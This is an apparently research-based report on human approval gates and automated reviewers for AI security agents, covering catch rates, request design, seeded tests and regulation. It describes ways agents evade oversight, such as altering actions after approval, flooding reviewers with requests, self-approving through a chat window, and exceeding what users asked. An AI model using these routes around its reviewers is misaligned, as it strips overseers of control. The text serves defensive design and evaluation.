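Experts can still do badly on familiar work. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught missing information about as often as false statements, so an incomplete containment plan may be as hard to catch as a wrong one.

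Years of experience are also a poor measure of the relevant skill. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year in the job found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than more experienced analysts did. Bono attributes this to junior analysts spending more of their working day on reported phishing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers who rated themselves advanced in the programming language fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

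A reviewer who knows the subject can reach an answer before reading the agent's. Someone who works with the payment server every day may notice that the "suspicious" traffic is the nightly backup, while a more senior analyst from another team sees only what the agent included in the request. This is a good reason to send requests to people who know the affected system, if they can answer in time. A reviewer at work can also phone the server's owner, which participants in most of these experiments couldn't do.

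But participants in experiments also see far more mistakes than a good agent would make. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in Bono's trial 20% of the "malicious" verdicts were. Microsoft claims that no more than 1% of Defender's automatic containment actions are wrong. An analyst who received five requests a day from an agent with a 1% error rate would see a wrong one about every twenty working days. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how carefully someone checks after a month of correct requests.

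## Designing the request and sharing the review with software

The information in an approval request affects how many mistakes the reviewer catches. A team that builds its own approval gate can choose that information, and can also have software check each proposal before a person does or instead of a person.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask for approval while the agent is working. It compares their requests on six points:

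- what the person approves
- how much work one approval covers
- what triggers the request
- which answers the person can give
- how the product reduces interruptions
- what information it shows

Most of the 15 request approval for one command at a time and show little more than its text. A few show a file before and after a change, or a summary the person can expand, but usually only for file edits and plans, which are less common requests.

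### One action or the whole plan

Approving a whole plan takes fewer decisions than approving each step, and the reviewer can see how the steps fit together. That gives the reviewer a better chance of noticing a missing step, such as changing the stolen password during a cleanup.

If a reviewer approves an agent's whole plan at the start, the agent may discover something halfway through that makes the rest of the plan wrong. One compromise is to approve the plan once, then require a new approval for any step that is hard to undo or wasn't in the plan.

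Analysts can also approve several actions together. Microsoft lets them select multiple pending actions of the same type, such as quarantining files. This saves time when one attack produces fifty similar requests, but one click can then approve the same mistake in all of them.

### Two requests to isolate the same server

Suppose an agent mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware, as in the earlier example, and asks to isolate the server. A poor request might look like this:

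> Run isolate_device on srv-app-07?
> Reason: ransomware behaviour. Confidence: 0.91.
> Approve / Reject

A better request for the same action, with illustrative details, might contain the following:

| Part of the request | What the analyst reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Cut srv-app-07 off from the network, once |
| Effect | Customers can't place orders; 212 connections are open now |
| Evidence for an attack | One program has renamed 18,400 files since 14:02 (link to log) |
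| Evidence against | The same program ran on two other servers last night without damage (link to log) |
| Not checked | Planned changes: the agent's copy of the change calendar is nine days old |
| Who would know | The server's owner, with a phone number |
| Undoing it | Reconnecting takes 2 minutes; in the last rehearsal, orders took another 25 to resume |
| Answers | Isolate / Suspend the program instead / Investigate further / Reject this action / Reject all containment of this server |
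| If nobody answers by 14:10 | Suspend the program and call the second analyst |

The agent is equally wrong in both cases, but the second request shows the analyst which fact is missing and whom to call. It takes longer to read, though an analyst given the first request would have to spend part of the review finding that information.

The description of the effect should come from the company's own records where possible, rather than from the agent. An agent that is wrong about what a server does will probably also be wrong about what happens when the server goes offline.

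An approval request should show prominently whether someone can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends including this in the request, along with the recovery method. In the survey, 77% of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. This figure is self-reported, so the true one may be lower.

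### Showing consequences instead of commands

A reviewer may learn very little from a command's text about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative approval requests in 31 of its 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Someone who approves running a setup script, for example, also approves whatever code it contains. The paper concludes that people can't make informed decisions from such requests.

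Its alternative is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area. The agent can inspect and undo them, and the user reviews the remaining changes before they become permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

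A security team could review changes to configuration files this way, but not the isolation of a live server, which affects people immediately. A request to isolate a server therefore has to describe the expected effect, for instance by listing the connections that isolation would cut.

Even an accurate description of one action can hide a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to object.

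Hossain and colleagues designed an approval request that repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states the combined consequence of this action and earlier ones. Each statement links to the logged events behind it. They compared it with three simpler designs, assigning 20 volunteers to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them for actions that would have violated the user's instructions.

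| What the request showed | Catch rate (*c*) | False rejection rate (*f*) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

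Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the evidence. Organising it around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with each design.

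The better requests also made people reject more correct actions, which matters for containment. With the payment-server values used earlier, using the consequence-based request instead of the short description would raise the gate's net benefit from about $3,700 to $6,500 per proposal. The change pays for itself only if a wrong action costs more than about $7,700, which rules out most laptops. These figures are probably optimistic, because requests to approve wrong actions were much more common in the experiment than they would be at work.

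### Answers, expiry and silence

An analyst who can only approve or reject has no good answer when the evidence is incomplete. Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* describes a third button, "Go hunt", which opens a search tool. Some other products let the analyst edit the action or attach comments. During an attack, a smaller, temporary action is often more useful than further investigation alone, because the attacker keeps working while the analyst searches.

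A rejection can also be ambiguous. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. The study therefore recommends separate options for refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. For example, an analyst who won't isolate the ordering server because customers need it doesn't want the agent to block the server's address at the firewall instead.

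Many products reduce interruptions by offering an "always allow" option. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, this is the most common method and has the worst long-term effect on security, because each click permanently widens what the agent may do. People may also click it because they are tired of being asked. For containment actions such as isolating a server, an approval should normally cover one action on one target and expire within minutes, because the evidence may no longer hold an hour after the analyst agreed.

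The team must also decide what happens if nobody answers a request. Microsoft warns that pending actions can hold up its automated investigations. A request can name a fallback, such as calling another analyst or taking a smaller step, but the fallback must be something the agent may do without approval. Otherwise, the agent could take a restricted action just by waiting.

### Deciding in advance

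People can also settle some decisions before any requests arrive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, for example by buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

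One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and people decided the rest. The third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The third group had to answer 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for the first group, but it blocked fewer of the actions that went too far. The first group blocked 59.6% of them, the second 53.9% and the third 39.6%. After adjustment, the third group's blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

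Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as requests. They then approved 67% of the excessive requests, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything.

Yan's experiment doesn't establish why the rule writers approved more. They may have felt that they had already taken precautions. Yan also recruited some of them later, without randomizing, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a security team that puts nearly every action in the "wait for approval" tier leaves most of its decisions to the analyst on shift.

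### The approved action must be the one that runs

A well-designed request gives no protection if the agent can change the action after the analyst approves it. For example, an analyst might approve isolating one server, but the agent could then isolate a different one, or reuse the approval the next day. The log would show an approval for an action that nobody had reviewed.

European rules for online payments address a similar problem by requiring the code that approves a payment to be tied to the amount and the recipient, so that changing either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. Software that the agent can't control stores the full details of the proposed action and generates the approval request from that stored copy. When the person approves, the software runs the stored action once, before the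 approval expires. If the agent submits different details, nothing runs.

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks that developers use to run agents. They could test eight for whether an action can be altered after approval, and four allowed it. They could test seven for limits on the number of approval requests, and none had any, so an agent could flood the reviewer with requests until one was approved.

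The request should also name the specific machine to be acted on, because a network address may belong to one computer when the analyst approves the action and another by the time it runs. The software should check that it still has the right machine before acting. These measures don't help if the analyst approves a wrong action that the request describes accurately.

### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

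The automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent is a language model that classifies proposed actions as safe or dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for a dangerous action, and an attacker's instructions hidden in a document don't reach the classifier directly. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check examines only those. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the two checks together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

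In one test, people rejected only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Anthropic reports enough detail about that test to work out how people's decisions and the classifier's overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person would raise the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points, or one more dangerous command for every 176 reviewed.

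The person contributed less than the 13.6% catch rate would suggest. People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 at that rate. Those commands were apparently harder for people too, although a few commands shown to many testers could have produced the same pattern.

Who has the final say also matters. If the classifier could only warn, and people decided exactly as they did in the study, only the 137 commands that both reviewers opposed, or 13%, would stay blocked. A warning would presumably make people more careful, but the study didn't test one. After a block, the agent in Anthropic's product usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, can't go ahead in this mode even if the user agrees.

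#### Reasons to keep the person

The planted commands were plainly dangerous, so the test provides little evidence about cases that require judgment. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user.

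Some evidence from real use favours the classifier. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to the two modes, so differences in the users or their work could explain part of the gap.

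A person may also have information that the software lacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that even a perfect model can't resolve a decision that depends on facts nobody has given it. In the migration example, a software reviewer with the same nine-day-old calendar as the agent would probably approve the isolation too. A company can fill some of these gaps by giving the software better data, but it can't record everything its employees know.

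Suppose that half of an agent's wrong proposals are detectable from the logs, and that software catches 90% of those but none of the others. It then catches 45% of all wrong proposals. An analyst who rereads the same logs will add little. One who phones the owners of the affected systems, and so catches 40% of the errors that the logs don't reveal, raises the total to 65%. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate why it probably makes sense to ask the analyst about what the software couldn't check.

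Adding a second automated reviewer may help less than it seems, because both reviewers can make the same mistake. Kodathala and colleagues gave harmful requests to 15 language models from nine vendors. The models refused only 30% of the requests when given the agent's own description, and all 15 approved one action whose harmful part the agent had left out. They refused 98%, including that action, when the request was generated from the actual action. Better information therefore helped far more than another model with the same misleading description would have. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests generated from the actual action, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials.

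Automated review can also be hard for the customer to inspect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer they could not inspect or control very well. To tell whether the reviewer makes systematic mistakes, a security team would need to know which actions it approved and on what evidence.

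Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include isolating a payment server. For such actions, a team could let the software reject proposals first and send the rest to an analyst. But the analyst would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, because they would be rarer. If six of a day's 60 proposals are wrong, and the software stops three of those and none of the correct ones, the analyst sees three mistakes among 57 requests.

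## Testing whether a live gate works

Managers can spot some kinds of careless reviewing in an approval gate's log, but they can't calculate the catch rate from it, because nobody knows which of the agent's proposals were wrong. To measure the catch rate, a team needs seeded tests, in which it plants wrong proposals of its own.

### What the log can show

If 10% of proposals are wrong and reviewers never refuse a correct one, a perfect reviewer approves 90% of requests, one who catches 46% of the mistakes approves 95.4%, and one who checks nothing approves 100%. A manager who knew the agent's error rate could eventually tell these reviewers apart by their approval rates. A manager who didn't know it could not, because a 95.4% approval rate could also come from a perfect reviewer checking an agent that is wrong 4.6% of the time, and a 100% rate could come from an agent that makes no mistakes.

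Real reviewers also refuse some correct proposals, which hides the problem further. Someone who catches 46% of mistakes and refuses 5% of correct proposals approves 90.9% of requests, almost the same share as the perfect reviewer.

Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the agent with the agent's measured error rate, since someone who never overrules an agent that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing. The comparison requires many proposals. If 1% of proposals are wrong, there is a 55% chance that 60 in a row contain no mistakes, so a reviewer who approves all 60 may have checked every one. For 300 in a row, the chance is 5%. An agent that makes 60 proposals a day reaches 300 in five days, but one that makes five a day takes two months.

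The other entries in the log have similar limits.

| Log entry | Possible sign of poor checking | Other explanations and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Approval takes less time than reading the request | A long decision may include a coffee break |
| Evidence opened | The reviewer never follows the links | The request may already show enough, and opening a log isn't reading it |
| Edits | The reviewer never changes a complicated plan | The plans may need no changes |
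| Rejections | They become rarer as the shift goes on | The later proposals may be better |
| Later reversals | Colleagues often undo approved actions as mistakes | Some mistakes never come to light |

Trends may be more useful than single figures. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for complex requests that take no longer than simple ones. They also suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these checks could stop working once reviewers know about it. For example, an analyst who knows that a manager watches decision times can leave a request open while doing something else.

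Later reversals of approved actions come closest to measuring the catch rate. Suppose senior analysts confirm over a year that 30 rejections were justified, and the company discovers that 20 approved actions were mistakes. Reviewers then caught 30 of the 50 known mistakes, or 60%. The true rate is lower if other mistakes went unnoticed, and the team can't tell from the log how many did. The team also needs to separate corrections from routine recovery, because reconnecting a cleaned laptop looks much like undoing a mistaken isolation.

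### How to run a seeded test

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest that banks periodically test reviewers with planted wrong actions and measure how many they catch, alongside approval times, edits and rejections. They call this habituation testing. Their working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sets out how a bank could document what an agent may do and the evidence that its controls work.

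The agent's own past mistakes are the best source of test proposals, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot. A team can take them from the trial it used to measure the agent's error rate, then change the names and times. Ghanem proposes checking for this kind of difference by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by the miss rate on mistakes planted independently. If reviewers miss 54% of the agent's mistakes and 30% of the invented ones, the ratio is 1.8, and a test using only invented mistakes would make the gate look much safer than it is.

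The reviewer won't be able to detect some of the agent's mistakes from anything they can look up. The reviewer isn't at fault for missing these, but the team should still include them in the test, because the gate would let them through in real use.

The software that carries out approved actions should block the test action, and the agent should have no way to alter that block. The team should try the block on a spare machine first. Hsu and colleagues specify wrong but benign actions, which would limit the damage if the block failed, but a reviewer may look less carefully at a harmless action than at a request to isolate the payment server. Somebody on the shift also has to know about the test, because a conscientious reviewer may phone the server's owner or start containing the imaginary attack by hand.

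Tests should be rare enough that the queue still looks normal. In the illustrative day of 60 proposals, one test raises the number of wrong ones from six to seven. Keeping tests relatively rare is harder when the agent is more accurate. If it makes 25 proposals a week and 1% are wrong, one test a week makes planted mistakes four times as common as real ones. Reviewers will then probably catch a larger share of mistakes than they would without the tests, since people find common targets more reliably than rare ones.

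An edit that removes the mistake should count as a catch. A request for more information should have its own category, because the reviewer might still have approved the action afterwards. The team should also include correct proposals in the test, as Ghanem suggests, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. These can be requests from old incidents with known outcomes, if the software blocks their effects too.

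The team should tell the reviewer within minutes that the request was a test, especially if the reviewer approved it, because they may otherwise tell colleagues that a working server is offline. It helps to show the reviewer the evidence that would have revealed the mistake. The team should then label the test in the log so nobody later counts it as a real incident.

### What the tests cost

At ten minutes each, 96 tests take 16 hours of review, which costs about $1,250 at the $78 an hour used earlier. The tests also delay real requests, which may matter more than the cost. With one analyst and five requests an hour, adding one test per 12-hour day raises the mean time to a decision from 60 minutes to about 65. With two analysts sharing the queue, the same test adds about five seconds. A team whose queue is too full for testing therefore has a staffing problem to solve first.

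Pausing tests during real incidents is sensible for safety, but the team would then measure only how well reviewers check when they have time, and would overestimate how well they check on a busy shift. An exercise that replays a past incident at full speed can help show how they perform under pressure, though the reviewers will know it's an exercise.

Reviewers may also resent being tricked. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. A reviewer who fears a bad score can reject any action they doubt, which leaves more real attacks running. It seems fairer to tell reviewers that they will be tested, but not when. The first piece of feedback would reveal the tests anyway.

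A reviewer's score on 12 tests is a poor basis for judging them. Someone who catches half of all mistakes in the long run will usually score between three and nine, so a ranking based on these scores would mostly reflect luck.

Reviewers who expect tests will probably check more carefully. This helps if the tests continue for as long as the gate does, and Ghanem recommends them partly to keep reviewers in practice. If the team tests for three months and then stops, the catch rate may fall below the measured one. The team should also keep its test proposals secret and replace them regularly, because analysts will describe them to one another and, as Ghanem points out, an attacker who learned what a test set contains could exploit it.

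### How many tests are enough

For a measured catch rate *c* and *n* independent tests, the margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

If *c* is near 50%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes 96 tests. Eight reviewers who each get one test a week would complete them in 12 weeks.

| Tests | Weeks with eight reviewers | Margin if they catch about half | Highest plausible miss rate if they catch all |
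|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Just over 1 | 31 points | 26% |
| 30 | About 4 | 18 points | 10% |
| 96 | 12 | 10 points | 3% |
| 384 | 48 | 5 points | 0.8% |

Reviewers can get a perfect score on a short test even if they sometimes miss mistakes. Those who miss 10% of mistakes still have a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. A low catch rate can show up in fewer tests. If reviewers miss all of the first ten, their catch rate is very probably below 26%, and there is little reason to wait for the other 86.

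These figures assume that every test is a separate case. If the team writes only 12 proposals and shows each one to all eight reviewers, it gets 96 results, but the reviewers will tend to miss the same hard proposals. With a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers' results on the same proposal, the 96 results give about as much information as 40 independent tests, and the margin of error grows to more than 15 points.

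It is even harder to tell whether a gate is getting worse. The difference between two rounds of 96 tests has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a fall from 50% to 40% could easily be chance. The average can also hide large differences between kinds of action. If only 12 of the 96 tests involve servers, the team knows very little about how well reviewers check requests to isolate one.

### What to do about a bad result

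Before testing, a team should decide what catch rate it needs. In the earlier payment-server example, the gate was cheaper than forbidding the action only if reviewers caught more than about 62% of wrong proposals. Suppose reviewers catch 44 of 96 wrong proposals in a test, or 46%. The plausible range for their true catch rate is 36% to 56%, which is entirely below 62%, so the team has enough evidence to change something.

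The right change depends on why reviewers miss mistakes. If the misses come mostly late in a shift or when the queue is long, the team can cut the number of requests or rotate reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting a missed test trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. A break disrupts little work, but retraining someone after a single miss would often be a response to bad luck.

Ghanem also recommends measuring how many planted mistakes reviewers catch without seeing the agent's recommendation. If they catch 80% alone but 46% when they can see it, they are probably deferring to the agent. Ghanem, like Mitchell and colleagues, proposes having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation. At a containment gate, the analyst would read the evidence and choose an action before seeing the agent's choice. This takes longer, and it won't help if reviewers do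 equally badly alone. In Bono's email trial, analysts without the agent's verdicts accepted nearly as many false accusations as analysts who had them. A team in that position needs better evidence in the request, or reviewers who know the affected systems.

If another round of tests shows no improvement, the team can narrow the agent's authority, for example by letting it suspend a program but not isolate the server. Otherwise, it can keep the gate but stop counting it as a safeguard. In Hsu and colleagues' classification, an agent belongs in the tier where a person approves every material action only if the logs show that people take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If people approve by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, even though the software still asks for approval. The organisation would then have to rely on its other controls to justify the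 agent's authority. For the payment server, that means planning for the same $10,000 of expected harm per proposal as if the agent acted alone.

A gate's catch rate needs to be measured again after a set period, or sooner if a change to the model could alter its behaviour, because a new model may make mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to recognise. Hsu and colleagues' scheme applies the same time limits to evidence for an agent's reliability.

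### European law and official guidance

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override or reverse their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

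Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require seeded tests. A company could make every reviewer aware of automation bias and still have a gate that catches only one mistake in ten. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the provider and the organisation using the system. At an approval gate, the provider designs the request, but the customer usually decides how many requests each analyst gets and how much time they have.

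These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

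Most security tools will probably fall outside the high-risk rules anyway. In critical infrastructure, the rules cover "safety components", and recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, according to ai-act-law.eu's unofficial copy, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't impose duties. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which draws on draft guidelines, gives the example of software that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks and alerts security staff. The Commission doesn't consider this software high-risk.

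That example covers software that only raises alerts and runs independently of the systems that control the physical grid. A containment agent that can disconnect one of those control systems could affect the electricity supply, so the example doesn't necessarily apply to it. There may be exceptions elsewhere too. An earlier Commission document treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, but the 2026 amendment has since narrowed the definition of a safety component.

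In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) announced jointly with the US National Security Agency. It covers the security of AI agents in general, not their use in cyber defence. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* says it advises building in security controls from the outset and deploying agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks. A security team could apply this by starting with approval requests for actions on laptops, running seeded tests there, and letting the agent propose server isolations only once reviewers had reached the catch rate the team needs.

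## Reading evaluations in which the approver is simulated

Seeded tests require a working gate and analysts who use it every day. Researchers who design agents often have neither, so they replace the analyst with a simulated approver. The safety figure they publish then depends partly on how good they assumed the approver to be.

### Why researchers use a stand-in

Simulated approval costs far less than human approval. Kodathala and colleagues obtained 6,120 decisions from language models for $8.48, including the cost of a model they later excluded. At ten minutes each and $78 an hour, the same number of decisions by analysts would cost nearly $80,000. The researchers also ran 27,108 trials with simple programs as the approver, which would take one analyst more than two years at the same pace.

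A program can also judge the same request many times without learning from it. The study compared nine approval designs on the same attacks with the same random numbers, so that differences in the results would come from the designs. An analyst would probably recognise an attack they had already seen under another design.

Access is another obstacle, because companies rarely let outsiders study live incidents and few SOCs would let researchers insert wrong isolations into the queue during an attack. Barbieri and colleagues could publish their 200 real incidents only in anonymised form, and no analyst approved or rejected the models' plans. Barbieri's team inferred approval for the analysts' own isolations, and the records contained no restorations, so none of the 200 human responses could have broken the approval policy.

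### What each stand-in assumes

The most pessimistic simulated approver accepts every request. In one of the nine designs that Kodathala and colleagues tested, the agent asks for a "yes" in its own chat window. A hijacked agent can supply that "yes" itself, so every attack on this design succeeds by construction.

The most optimistic way to simulate an approver is to give it the right answer. The paper's strictest simulated approver works out what request the user's task should have produced and rejects any request that differs. The paper calls this approver "circular and better than any person" and treats its results as an upper bound. It is circular because the software under test also generates the expected request.

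Other work makes a similar assumption less openly. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes an approval request for web-browsing agents that shows what a click will do. In one example, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button sends 5,000 to an attacker. An ordinary request repeats the button's label, and the user approves it. The improved request shows the transfer and the recipient, and the example assumes that the user rejects it. The design puts the right facts on the screen, but the example can't show how often people would read them.

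Kodathala and colleagues also simulated approvers that make mistakes. One reads only the prominent parts of a request and misses each kind of change with a set probability, such as 20% for a change to the name in an email address and 5% for an obviously different website. Another approves 30% of requests unread and judges the rest correctly. A third treats the agent's explanation as true whenever the request includes one. The researchers chose these probabilities themselves.

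Changing the simulated approver can change whether a safeguard appears to work. In one experiment, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting something else. When the request contained only the agent's description, the attack succeeded 54% of the time. Generating the request from the actual action reduced the success rate to 3% with the perfect approver. With the approver who trusts the agent, the rate stayed at 54% because the new request still included the agent's explanation, and it fell to 5% when the explanation was removed.

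An "allow similar" button had opposite effects on two of the simulated approvers when the agent tried to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient. The button lowered this attack's success rate from 20% to zero with the approver who reads the prominent parts, but raised it from 30% to 70% with the one who sometimes approves without reading. A study that used only one of these approvers would have missed the opposite effect on the other.

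#### Delays, scripts and thresholds

Some simulated approvers don't judge anything. The analyst in Canale's response simulation takes a realistic time to answer but has no stated error rate. Real analysts would contain fewer than the 32 attacks in that result if they wrongly dismissed some alerts.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* describes a rule engine for security alerts and reports that its human-approval feature passed all ten tests. Each test had an expected outcome fixed in advance, and the description of the experiment mentions no participating analysts. A pass means that the software handled a decision correctly, whoever or whatever supplied it. The developers ran no long-term pilot with security administrators and didn't measure how often the system responded wrongly. Medium-risk alerts, which need approval, took 31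 seconds to process on average, but most of that time was spent on the language model, and an administrator's decision could take far longer.

A fixed threshold can also stand in for an analyst. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) studied how the display of an AI's confidence affects which alerts people escalate, using public network records and no human participants. They modelled an analyst who sees only a label as a rule that escalates an alert if the estimated chance of an attack is at least 50%. The threshold was 70% for an analyst misled by badly presented confidence scores and about 9% for one who sees the proposed display. The 9% threshold is the best one if a missed attack counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

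The 70% rule missed more attacks than the 50% rule, but a stricter rule using the same scores can never miss fewer. The interesting question is whether a bad display makes analysts behave like the 70% rule, and the simulation assumes that it does. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose an experiment with people as future work.

#### Approvers who get tired

One of the approvers in the authorisation study by Kodathala and colleagues becomes less careful as requests accumulate. As in Turan's fatigue model, the rate of decline is an assumption.

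In the authorisation study's central setting, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions if the software asked about everything, 62% if it asked about nothing, and 31% if it asked only about payment amounts and new payees. This ranking changed when the researchers assumed a different rate of fatigue, so a team can't use the simulation to choose a policy until somebody measures that rate.

#### Language models as analysts

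When a language model plays the approver, the result depends heavily on the model and its instructions, even though its ability to read a request and give reasons makes it look more like a person than a threshold does. Turan told a model to judge 125 coding actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The majority view of the three matched Turan's own labels only 74% of the time, so the labels treated as correct in such a test are also partly one person's opinion.

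Results also depend on the choice of model. Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 models only the agent's description of each action, and individual models caught between 13% and 52% of the attacks. When the requests were generated from the actual actions, each model caught 90–100%.

That high catch rate is unlikely to carry over to containment. The models could compare each request with the user's instructions, so an extra recipient on an email stood out. An analyst deciding whether to isolate a server has no such instructions.

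If a language model will review actions in deployment, a test of that model measures the actual reviewer rather than a simulated one, although the test cases may still be too easy.

### When the formula decides the result

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) argues against reviewing every alert, using a mathematical model in which analysts have fixed accuracy. The analysts review a share *s* of the AI's alerts, and the system acts on the rest automatically. However many alerts they review, the analysts accept 90% of those about real attacks and 5% of the false alarms. In the terms used for approval gates, their catch rate is 95%, the share of false alarms they reject, and their false rejection rate is 10%, the share of real attacks they reject.

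The AI raises an alert for 98.36% of attacks. The chance that the system acts on an attack is therefore

0.9836 × [0.90 × *s* + (1 − *s*)]

This is 97.1% when analysts review about an eighth of the alerts and 88.5% when they review all of them. The formula guarantees this drop, which Aljumaily and colleagues call counterintuitive. It assumes that the system responds correctly to every real attack that nobody reviews, so review can only remove correct responses. Even an analyst who accepted 99.9% of real attacks would lower the total. The paper lists this assumption among its limitations.

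The detection rate also leaves out responses to harmless events. In the model, 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events include 200 attacks and 9,800 harmless events. Moving from one-eighth review to full review misses about 17 more attacks but prevents about 1,170 responses to harmless events. Full review is therefore better unless missing an attack does more than about 68 times as much harm as responding to a harmless event.

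The paper recommends an intermediate amount of review, but its equations don't support that if every error of a given kind does the same amount of harm. Both error rates change linearly with *s*, so the best policy is to review either everything or nothing. An intermediate amount could be best if analysts got tired or reviewed the most doubtful alerts first, but the model includes neither effect.

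The assumed catch rate matters more than the assumed false rejection rate. In Microsoft's email trial, aided analysts wrongly rejected 12% of correct accusations, close to the 10% assumed in this model, but caught only 46% of wrong ones, compared with the assumed 95%. At a 46% catch rate, full review would let through responses to 7.7% of harmless events instead of 0.7%.

### How large the error can be

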